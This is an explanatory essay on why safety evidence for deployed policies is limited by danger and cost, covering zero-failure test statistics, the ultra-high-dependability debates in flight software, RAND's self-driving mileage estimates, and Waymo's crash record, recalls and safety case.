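# The cost of running a policy to test it: how danger and expense limit safety evidence before deployment

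## Why testing a policy means running it, and how many runs a claim needs

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The word comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which programs improve by trial and error, but it also covers rules that an engineer or a doctor wrote by hand. Software that steers a car, doses insulin or carries out errands on a computer follows a policy. Before relying on a policy, people want to know how often it fails, and they can seldom find out by reading the rule. A learned policy may consist of millions of numbers, and even a short handwritten rule has to work in a world that its author described only in part. So people run the policy and count the failures. When a run can injure someone, break equipment or cost a lot of money, they can do only a few runs, which give weak evidence about rare failures.

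A commuter has two roads home, and she takes the motorway unless the radio reports a jam. That rule is her policy. Each drive home is a rollout, or run, which means one execution of the policy from start to finish, in the world or in a simulator. The log of a drive (where the car was, which turning she took, when she got home) is a trajectory. To estimate how often the rule makes her late, she can follow it for a few months and count the late evenings. This is on-policy evaluation, which means estimating a policy's performance by running that policy. She can instead use the logs of a neighbour who makes the same trip but picks roads by a different rule. This is off-policy evaluation, which means estimating a policy's performance from data that another policy produced. Her rule is then the target policy, the one she wants to judge, and the neighbour's is the data-gathering policy, which the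 literature calls the behaviour policy.

A late evening does little harm, so the commuter can take as many runs as she likes. In other settings harm, money or time may limit the number, and each limit has different remedies. Harm to people or property is the limit when failures are dangerous even in testing. An insulin controller that gives the wrong dose does the same damage during a test as it would afterwards. Money is the limit when every run uses staff, hardware or computing, whether or not anything goes wrong. Time is the limit when runs are slow, or when failures are so rare that years pass between them. Splitting the runs among a hundred copies working in parallel divides the calendar time by a hundred, but the bill stays roughly the same and the expected number of failures does not change. A simulator removes the harm and usually most of the bill, but the policy may behave differently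 in the simulator than in the world.

### Counting clean runs

The least demanding claim about a policy is that its failure rate lies below some limit. Suppose the policy fails in a fraction p of its runs and the runs are independent of one another. One run goes well with probability 1 − p, and n runs in a row go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, a hundred clean runs would still turn up 37% of the time, so a hundred clean runs are no great evidence that p is lower. Three hundred clean runs would turn up only 5% of the time. To find the number of runs that a claim needs, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C, where C is the required confidence, and solve for n:

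n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

A policy passes a zero-failure test only if it completes a number of runs, fixed in advance, without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the test needs n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) runs. The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator is about −p, so n is roughly 3/p. For a limit of 1%, the exact answer is 299 runs. For fatal road crashes, the same calculation gives hundreds of millions of miles.

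The 95% means that a policy whose true failure rate is 1% or more passes the test at most one time in twenty. The chance that a passing policy is safe also depends on how good the policies submitted for testing were, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

If any runs fail, the tester can use the exact binomial bound, usually called the Clopper–Pearson bound after the two statisticians who introduced it. The 95% upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing no more failures than were observed. When no runs fail, this reduces to the formula above. With one failure, the tester needs 473 runs in total to bring the bound down to 1%.

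The more familiar textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, is badly wrong here. With zero failures it has zero width, which would mean that a handful of clean runs had proved the policy perfect. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact bound for this reason. Its procedure is for a buyer who has to accept or reject a vendor's policy and can only give it situations and watch its actions. The paper calculates that showing, at 90% confidence, that a policy fails less than 5% of the time takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails, 306 if ten fail and 2,275 if a hundred fail. In the last case the observed failure rate is 4.4%, and nearly all the runs are needed to distinguish that from 5%.

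Estimating a failure rate takes far more runs than bounding it. Suppose a regulator wants to estimate the rate to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence. The chance scatter in a count of rare events is about the square root of the count, so she needs to see roughly 380 failures, almost regardless of how rare they are. For a policy that fails 1% of the time, that takes about 38,000 runs, compared with 299 for the bound. If each failure causes an injury, the test also causes about 380 injuries, and neither more money nor parallel running can reduce that number.

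### What the test does to good policies

A zero-failure test protects the public well, but it often rejects developers' policies that are safer than required. If the test has 3/p₀ runs, where p₀ is the limit on the failure rate, a policy exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time, as intended. A policy three times safer than the limit averages one failure per test and passes only 37% of the time. A policy ten times safer passes 74% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a policy has to be nearly sixty times safer than the limit.

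The way out is to allow a few failures and run for longer. With a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, the trade looks like this:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | A policy three times safer passes | A policy ten times safer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 37% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 53% | 92% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 86% | over 99% |

So the tester can buy fairness to good policies with runs, and whoever cannot afford the runs will turn many good policies away.

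Low pass rates also make a pass less trustworthy. Suppose developers submit a hundred policies, of which ninety are exactly at the limit and ten are three times safer. On average, four or five of the ninety pass by luck and about four of the ten pass on merit, so more than half of the approved policies are no better than the limit, even though every test was sound at 95%. Haroon and Fleming (2026) make the same point in *Certified Safety Curation* about a related certificate for the data used to train a policy. The guarantee limits how often the procedure both certifies and errs, so when certificates are rare, the share of bad ones among them can exceed the nominal error rate. A developer who tests many variants and keeps whichever passes has the same problem. The usual remedy is to make each test stricter as the number of tests grows, as GS and colleagues do when they test one policy under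 nine or more disturbances.

A test can stop at the first failure, because that failure already decides the result. Stopping there limits the test to one failure and makes it short for a bad policy. A policy that fails in a tenth of its runs lasts about ten runs on average. Safer policies take longer to test. One that fails once in a thousand runs will on average go through 259 of the 299 runs, and a pass always takes all 299. The limit of one failure applies to each attempt separately, so a developer who repairs the policy and starts again exposes people to a possible second failure. Stopping early also doesn't limit how bad a single accident may be.

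### A billion hours without a failure

The same reasoning applies outside machine learning, and engineers worked it out for flight software, which must meet very strict requirements. The most quoted figure in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per 10⁹ hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure across a thousand aircraft flying for thirty years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. Under the 3/p rule, supporting a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour takes 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years of running a single copy.

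Specialists had made the point in passing for some years before two 1993 papers presented the full argument. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculate how long it would take, on average, to see a system fail once in testing if its probability of failure in a ten-hour flight is 10⁻⁹. Testing one copy would take more than a million years. Testing ten copies at once, about the most they think budgets allow for such expensive equipment, would take 114,000 years.

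Most of Butler and Finelli's paper examines ways to avoid such long testing and rejects them. One is to test, fix each bug as it appears, and extrapolate the improvement. They try this on data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to under 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs in the experiment, the figures were between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The times are so long because frequent bugs show up early, leaving the ones that hardly ever show up.

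Redundancy is another way to claim a very low failure rate without measuring it directly. Separate teams write three versions of the program, and the majority decides the output. If each version errs on one input in a million, and the errors are independent, then two versions err together on about three inputs in 10¹². That figure depends on independence, and when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared errors than independence would allow. Testing also can't establish independence at the very low failure rates where it matters. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, two versions fail together a thousand times more often than independence predicts, and a century of testing would most likely not reveal it. They conclude that the field must either relax its requirements to levels that tests can reach or give up on measuring reliability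 by experiment, and they find neither option appealing.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable observer should believe after watching a system run without failure. If the observer starts from near-complete ignorance, after any failure-free period there is an even chance that the system will last as long again. Establishing an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours therefore takes 10⁹ hours of running without failure. Anyone who claims a median life of a million hours after a thousand-hour test must, in effect, have believed that figure before the test. That prior belief might be justified, but the test adds almost no support for it.

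There were broadly two replies, one of which was to prove the software correct. In *Formal Methods for Life-Critical Software*, Butler and Johnson (1993) accept the arithmetic and conclude that confidence should come from mathematical analysis. If engineers can prove that a program does what its specification requires, they don't need to test it for 114,000 years. Butler and Johnson concede that complete proofs, from requirements down to code, are rare in practice and out of reach for large systems. Littlewood and Strigini object more fundamentally that a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Proof is even harder for learned policies. GS and colleagues treat proving the absence of errors in a neural network that outsiders cannot inspect as computationally intractable.

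The other reply relied on control of the development process. DO-178B, the guideline for civil aircraft software at the time, set no numerical failure rate for software, on the grounds that no available method could support one. Instead, it prescribed how to write, review and test the code. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, sums up this attitude in *Scientific Certification*: "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried." But he also remarks in *What Is S/W Assurance?*, a set of slides from about 2011, that such standards work well in fields that change slowly, and that software had caused several aircraft incidents but no accidents. (That was before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software acting on a faulty sensor pushed the nose down.) Still, a good record is weaker evidence than it seems.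 Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded on all ten projects that used it, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success on the eleventh at 11/12, far below the confidence that a 10⁻⁹ requirement calls for.

Both replies seem right that testing is not the only source of evidence, but they don't explain how to turn the other evidence into a failure rate. The requirement is a number of failures per hour, whereas proofs and careful reviews are evidence that faults are absent. Rushby, in *Explaining Certification*, calls this gap a conundrum. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, suggest treating proof and good practice as evidence for a "probability of perfection", the chance that a system contains no relevant fault. They complain that people had been using their argument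 to defend DO-178B, and they deny having set a universal numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the money available. They add that cheaper computing had moved the limit by making very long tests on emulated hardware feasible, though the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment can be trusted.

Their 1993 paper also mentions what may be the most practical solution, which is to design the surrounding system so that no single piece of software has to be that reliable. The guidance for the British nuclear industry was to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however well it was built, and to rely on separate protective systems for the remaining safety. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is a large but feasible number.

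### When the arithmetic stops applying

All these figures assume that the runs are independent. Suppose a team makes 300 clean runs over thirty days, ten a day, and that whatever would make the policy fail (a type of weather, say, or a badly calibrated sensor) lasts all day and affects all ten runs alike. The team then effectively has thirty observations, and the upper confidence bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. GS and colleagues make their runs independent by resetting their simulator to a fresh random state before each one. Physical tests can't be reset this way, and runs on the same machine, at the same site and on the same afternoon share many conditions.

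The test conditions also have to resemble the conditions of use. A policy's failure rate depends on its environment, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert the rate in one environment into the rate in another. GS and colleagues tested a policy controlling a simulated four-legged robot. It failed in 0.8% of 10,000 runs, which puts its failure rate below about 1% with high confidence. When they added a modest amount of random noise to the policy's observations, it failed in 92% of runs. (These were failures to do the task; the policy broke no safety limit.) The 1% bound was correct for the noiseless robot but useless for one with noisy sensors, and more runs without noise would only have made the noiseless estimate more precise.

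Finally, the policy has to stay the same across all the runs being counted. After a failure, developers want to fix the fault and still count the earlier clean runs. Littlewood and Strigini warn against this where safety is at stake, because a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it could be. A cautious tester restarts the count from zero after every change. If a policy keeps learning while in use, its runs can't be counted together unless something else guarantees that the changes are small.

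### Borrowing another policy's runs

If running the target policy is too dangerous or too expensive, the only other real data comes from runs of a different policy, and it has to be corrected for that difference. Suppose the commuter from the earlier example has a neighbour who picks his road at random each evening, taking the motorway with probability 0.2 and the back road with probability 0.8. He is late on 2 of the 20 evenings he takes the motorway and 16 of the 80 evenings he takes the back road, or 18% of the time overall. The commuter wants to know how often she would be late if she took the motorway with probability 0.8.

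She can make her estimate without driving by giving each of his evenings an importance weight, a factor that corrects for outcomes that occurred more or less often than they would under the conditions of interest. Here the weight is the probability of the choice under her policy divided by its probability under his. A motorway evening counts 0.8/0.2 = 4 times, and a back-road evening counts 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times. The two late motorway evenings therefore count as 8 and the sixteen late back-road evenings as 4, so her estimate is 12 in 100, or 12%.

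This estimate is less precise than one from 100 evenings of her own would be, because most of the weight rests on 20 of the neighbour's 100 evenings. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted runs that would give the same precision. A standard approximation divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 100²/325, or about 31 evenings. The effective sample size falls as the two policies diverge, and it falls much faster when a run contains many choices in a row, because the weights then multiply. If the neighbour had never taken the motorway, there would be no motorway evenings to weight, and she could learn nothing from his logs about the road she plans to use.

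## Self-driving cars: the miles needed and the miles driven

Crashes on American roads kill more than 30,000 people a year, but Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. In 2013 the death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, or one death in about 92 million miles. Testers would therefore have to drive a self-driving car as safe as the average driver about 92 million miles, on average, to observe one death. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in automated mode between 2009 and 2015, about 1.4% of that distance.

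### How far a test fleet would have to drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. It starts with a zero-failure test that counts each mile as one run. To show with 95% confidence that they kill no more often than human drivers do, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour covers about 22 million miles a year, so the test would take 12.5 years.

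Real cars will have some fatal crashes, and a regulator may want to know the actual death rate. Estimating it to within a fraction δ of its value, at 95% confidence, requires observing about (1.96/δ)² deaths, or 96 for a precision of 20%. If the cars cause deaths as often per mile as human drivers do, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to observe that many, which would take 400 years.

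Most people would rather know whether the cars are safer than human drivers. Call the human rate H and the cars' true rate λ. The number of miles needed is then

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

The 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives cars that really are safer an 80% chance of passing. For cars that are 20% safer than people, the formula gives just over 11 billion miles, or 518 years of driving for the hundred cars. With 5 billion miles, such cars would pass only half the time. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so small improvements are extremely hard to show. A 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years.

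Injuries and minor crashes are more common than deaths, and the distances shrink in proportion:

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures seen | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
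| Rate 20% better than the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

People would also die in the larger tests. Estimating the fatality rate would take 96 deaths, showing a 20% improvement about 99, and showing a 5% improvement about 2,200. If the cars really are safer, human drivers would have killed slightly more people over the same miles, so the tests would not increase total deaths. But the regulator runs the test to find out whether the cars are safer.

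Even these distances are underestimates. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as a known constant, although many injuries and crashes go unreported and the death rate has fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles. At the pace of the following two decades, human drivers would become 20% safer in about nine years, long before a 500-year test was over. A regulator could require fewer miles by asking only that the cars be not much worse than people. For deaths, though, Kalra and Paddock conclude that no feasible amount of test driving can establish the cars' safety before release. They recommend simulation and other methods as well as test driving, pilot schemes in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability, and rules that change as evidence comes in.

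### A death during testing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a supervising driver behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in a 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

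The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which should have been plenty of time to stop. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her movement history each time the classification changed, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited another second because the developers had built in a delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent braking. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking whenever Uber's software was in control.

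The supervising driver was there to make up for faults like these. She had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards a phone streaming a television show, and she looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak supervision of its drivers as a contributing cause, along with its lack of measures against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom goes wrong. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

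A supervising driver can prevent a crash that takes several seconds to develop if she is watching, but she can do little about an error in the last second. Her attention is likely to be worst when the software is good, because she may go thousands of miles without being needed. Better software therefore reduces the number of emergencies, but it may also reduce the share of them that she catches.

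Supervision also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because when the driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done next. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers analyse such incidents afterwards to judge whether a crash would have followed, but that judgment is an inference rather than an observation. A supervised test is an on-policy evaluation of the car and the driver together, so a developer can observe the car's own crash rate only by running it without a supervising driver.

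### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google's project, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is almost exactly the distance in RAND's zero-failure test. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), a paper on insuring such cars, gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so Waymo drove more than a third of its miles in the next six months.

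Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars had 0.01 crashes per million miles in which someone was seriously injured or killed, compared with a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in the same places. That is about three crashes, where average drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small count, but the exact 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even the upper end is about 85% below the benchmark. Waymo's rate for crashes with any reported injury was 0.67 per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.77, and its rate for crashes in which an airbag went off was 0.29, compared with 1.61.

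RAND's table gives 161 million miles as the distance needed to compare injuries, assuming a 20% improvement. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 82%, which a few million miles would be enough to detect. Injuries became measurable because the fleet grew and the difference turned out to be so large. Waymo calculates that once the human benchmark covers more than 100 million miles, adding more barely changes the interval, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's own small number of crashes.

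The comparison depends a good deal on how Waymo builds the human benchmark. It takes police-reported crashes and mileage from the counties where its cars operate, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Location matters because the human rate of serious-injury crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. For crashes with any injury, Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the roughly 32% that nobody reports to the police. It doesn't adjust the figures for serious-injury crashes or crashes in which an airbag deploys, which probably favours the human drivers.

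Other choices may favour Waymo. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it describes the traffic that Waymo's cars might replace rather than a sober, attentive driver. The mileage data don't allow a correction for time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo also did the analysis itself, although it uses crash reports that federal rules require and publishes the data for others to check.

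In 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, provided an outside check. Its study, by Teoh and colleagues, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years, and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people would normally report to the police. This is consistent with Waymo's 82% because it covers a broader class of crashes, including some without injuries.

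A subtler problem is that many of the cars were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, finds that about half of all driverless crashes in federal records happened with no passenger aboard, close to the IIHS's own estimate of 48%. An empty car contains nobody who can be hurt. Among crashes above a minimum severity, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. When Jang counts only driverless cars with passengers, the 28% rises to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. (There were only 80 such crashes, and cars with passengers may take different routes at different hours.)

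Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82%. This seems a good answer. Even if putting passengers in the empty cars had doubled the number of serious-injury crashes, there would have been about six, compared with a benchmark of 58.

### Why deaths are still uncertain

Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. At RAND's rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have no deaths over that distance about 5.2% of the time, so even zero deaths would have fallen just short of the 95% standard. One death would be weak evidence that the fleet was safer, because average drivers would cause one death or none about a fifth of the time.

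Waymo's category "serious injury or worse" includes every crash in which anyone died, inside or outside the Waymo car and whoever was at fault, as long as something struck the Waymo car and it wasn't parked. In January 2025, a speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a red light in San Francisco and killed a person in one of them. An empty Waymo was waiting in the same queue, and under these rules the crash counts towards Waymo's rate. The comparison is fair because the benchmark treats human drivers the same way.

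RAND's death rate is only a rough guide to what Waymo should expect, because RAND counts people killed per mile, whereas Waymo counts its own vehicles involved in crashes. Suppose two cars drive 100 miles each and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has had a crash after 100. Comparing the crash rate of one company's cars with the number of crashes per mile in the whole population would therefore make the company look about twice as dangerous as it is. RAND's figure also covers freeways, country roads and motorcycles.

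If the difference in deaths is as large as the difference in injuries, it may be detectable soon. Using RAND's death rate for human drivers, a test that allows up to two deaths needs about 580 million miles. Cars with one-fifth the average driver's death rate would pass it 87% of the time. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 580 million around the end of 2027. If its cars were 20% less deadly than the average driver, detecting the difference would take more than fifty years at the same pace.

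None of these miles could have informed the decision to put the cars on the road without drivers, because the cars drove them after that decision. Waymo expanded city by city, a form of staged deployment, in which a developer releases a policy to gradually more people or places while watching its results. This resembles the pilot schemes that Kalra and Paddock recommended. Their claim that test driving alone couldn't establish safety before release has held up well. Waymo started driverless service on other grounds, and passengers and other road users carried the risk while the miles accumulated.

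### Which miles count for new software

All the figures so far are calculated as if one policy had driven the 271 million miles, but Waymo regularly updates its software, so the miles come from many versions. Littlewood and Strigini's warning against counting clean runs from before a repair applies to all these versions. Waymo would never collect enough miles for a claim about deaths if it restarted the count at each release, but if it counts every mile, the good record of older versions can mask a dangerous new one.

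Waymo pools miles from all software releases because splitting them would leave too few in each group. It also notes that vehicle-safety researchers have long grouped different versions of a technology, and even different manufacturers, to measure its overall effect, and that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown. These are good reasons to pool the miles when measuring how Waymo's service has affected crash rates so far. The pooled miles don't establish whether next month's software is safe, and Waymo says it relies on other methods for that.

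An insurer who has to set a price for a new release can't avoid the question, and statisticians have a compromise for it. Jang treats each release as a sudden change in the risk and estimates its crash rate by mixing its own record with the average of the others. In a simplified version of the model, which Jang works out for cities, the weight on a city's own record is

Z = kτ² / (kτ² + 1)

where k is the number of crashes that the city has recorded and τ measures how much cities differ from one another. With 100 crashes and a τ of 0.1, half of the estimate comes from the city's own record and half from the average. Jang applied the full model to 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas and found weights between 0.12 and 0.46, so even whole cities leaned mostly on the others.

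The same formula gives almost no weight to a single release's own record when it is applied to deaths. Ten million miles at the human rate would produce about 0.1 deaths. Even with a generous τ of 0.5, less than 3% of the estimate would come from the new software's own miles, and the rest would come from its predecessors. That may be good enough for setting an insurance premium, because errors even out over many insurance policies. But it is poor protection against a release with a serious new fault, which would look as safe as its predecessors until people got hurt.

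In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo stopped for a school bus and then drove around it while students were getting off. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. NHTSA (2025) noted that the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, so there had probably been other such incidents. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would sometimes set off again while its lights were still flashing. The recall was a software update to about 3,000 cars, which Waymo completed on 17 November 2025.

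A year later the regulator opened a second investigation, into the repair. NHTSA (2026) writes that most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November, and it is examining whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

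The later incidents show that the update didn't eliminate the problem, but not that it made no difference, because the fleet drove far more after the update than in any earlier period of the same length, and school districts had started to look for violations. To tell whether the violation rate fell, an investigator would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered before and after the update. Each encounter is a run, so she could ignore the millions of miles with no bus in sight. To show with 95% confidence that new software wrongly passes fewer than one bus in a thousand, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation. Waymo's crash statistics can't provide this evidence because they omit cars that pass a bus without hitting anyone.

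Software may not be the cause in every case. *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), a report in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, attributes one of the Austin incidents to an error in remote assistance, the service through which Waymo's staff advise cars in ambiguous situations. NTSB (2026) still lists the cause as undetermined, so the headline goes further than the investigators have. But if staff can affect what a car does, the policy on the road includes them, and a change in their training or workload may alter the failure rate as much as a new software release does.

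Something similar happened with roadworks. Waymo had restricted freeway driving after several incidents around construction zones. According to the recall report from NHTSA (2026), it began installing an update on 16 June 2026 and started returning to the freeways on 25 June, nine days later. In November, California barred its cars from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in which they entered active construction zones (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and issued another recall. It said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Nine days is little time to encounter enough roadworks to test a repair, though Waymo presumably also tested it in other ways.

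### Combining test miles with earlier belief

If a new release can't build up its own record quickly enough, some of the confidence in it has to come from elsewhere. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine prior confidence with test results. An observer assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, then adjusts those probabilities in light of the results. But hardly anyone can honestly assign a probability to every possible rate. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini argued that claims of extreme reliability depend mostly on prior belief. Strigini later helped develop conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the observer to specify only a small part of that belief. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), by Zhao, Strigini and colleagues, applied the method to self-driving cars.

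The observer has to commit herself to one statement, for example "I am 90% sure that these cars are at least ten times safer than human drivers." Many different sets of probabilities fit that statement. The method finds the one that leads to the least confidence after the test, and uses that. Let p be the highest acceptable death rate per mile, ε the lower rate that the developer aimed for, and θ the observer's prior confidence that the cars achieve ε. For a test without deaths, the worst case is easy to work out. Cars that meet the target only just meet it, and all the others are only just over the acceptable limit, where they are hardest to catch. After n miles without a death, the observer's confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

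θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If p is RAND's human death rate and ε is a tenth of it, an observer who starts out 90% sure reaches 95% confidence after about 76 million miles without a death, a little over a quarter of RAND's 275 million. An observer who starts out 50% sure needs 300 million miles, and one who starts out 10% sure needs 524 million. The 50% figure is higher than RAND's because RAND's distance only limits how often unsafe cars would pass.

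After one death, the observer also has to say how safe the cars could be. If she sets no limit, the worst case is that cars meeting the target never kill anyone, so the death rules them out and her confidence drops to zero. If the observer who was 90% sure assumes that no car could be more than a hundred times safer than human drivers, she needs roughly 500 million miles with one death, instead of 76 million with none.

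One objection to this method is that its answer depends on the prior belief. The same clean record of 76 million miles can satisfy one observer but fall far short for another who starts with a different prior, and a regulator can't use algebra to determine which of them is right. A developer also has a strong incentive to start out 90% sure. In the method's defense, it reduces the dispute to a single number that people can examine, and it assumes the worst case for everything else. The usual Bayesian calculation uses a full prior curve, which may look harmless but contain strong assumptions that nobody has defended. Somebody still has to justify the 90%, and they can't use the test miles to do it without counting those miles twice.

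In a 2020 paper, Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao show that basing the prior belief about new software on the previous version can lead to too much confidence, even for someone who is certain that the new version is better. Suppose the old version either never failed or always failed, with equal probability. An observer who applies that belief to the new version and sees one success concludes that it never fails. But the developers may have improved the bad version so that it now fails once in a thousand runs. In that case, there is still a 47% chance after a hundred successes that the new version has the fault, because the improvement made the fault rarer and therefore harder to find.

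### What Waymo claims before release

Waymo justifies each release with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The central claim is an "absence of unreasonable risk" in driving without a human. To support it, Waymo breaks down the hazards, sets acceptance criteria for them, and checks every candidate version against the criteria before release. The checks cover the vehicle's hardware and design, its driving behaviour, and how the company operates the service. A further analysis examines whether this approval process is adequate.

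Some of the evidence compares the software with an imagined driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger, a more demanding standard than the average driver in the crash statistics. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a relatively cheap way to study fatal crashes without waiting for new ones. But these are crashes that human drivers got into, and software may kill people in ways that humans don't. The Tempe car, which repeatedly changed its classification of a woman with a bicycle, is an example.

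The safety case can't include a measured death rate for the new version. Instead, Waymo claims that it looked for unreasonable risks, using a method it can defend, and found none. It then uses the crash record to test the approval process. Waymo argues that if approved versions keep doing well on the road, that is a reason to trust the process for the next version and the next city.

This is a sensible way to use the old miles, since the process changes more slowly than the software. But each release then counts as one run, and there are far fewer releases than miles. By Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, after fifty good releases in a row, the chance that the next one is good is only 51/52, or about 98%. The school-bus fault got through the process, and the update meant to correct it seems to have got through too, without fully solving the problem.

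Waymo also argues that waiting does harm. It cites a RAND study that modelled the release of self-driving cars under various assumptions and found that releasing cars only marginally safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. Human drivers do go on killing people in the meantime. But the argument depends on the first cars being at least slightly safer than people, and confirming a slightly lower death rate takes billions of miles.

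## Simulated driving: finding rare crashes with fewer runs

A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so developers can run a policy there before they know whether it is safe. They can also repeat the whole test for every new release, which they cannot do with a fleet on the road. But rare crashes are as rare in a realistic simulator as on the road, and every run takes computing time.

Suppose a policy crashes in one run out of a million, and its developer wants to estimate that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value. The standard error of a crash count is about the square root of the count, so she needs about 100 crashes, which takes about 100 million runs. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that estimating a failure probability p with relative error ε takes about 1/(pε²) runs.

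In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving program, on a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. About 3,500 laps took 936 hours on several rented servers with 36 processor cores each. That is at least 16 minutes of server time per lap, so 100 million laps would keep one server busy for about 3,000 years. At a dollar an hour, testing one version of the software would cost about $27 million. These laps did not simulate cameras, because Liu and colleagues gave the program the true positions of all road users. When O'Kelly and colleagues added camera images to their own simulator, it ran about 15 times slower.

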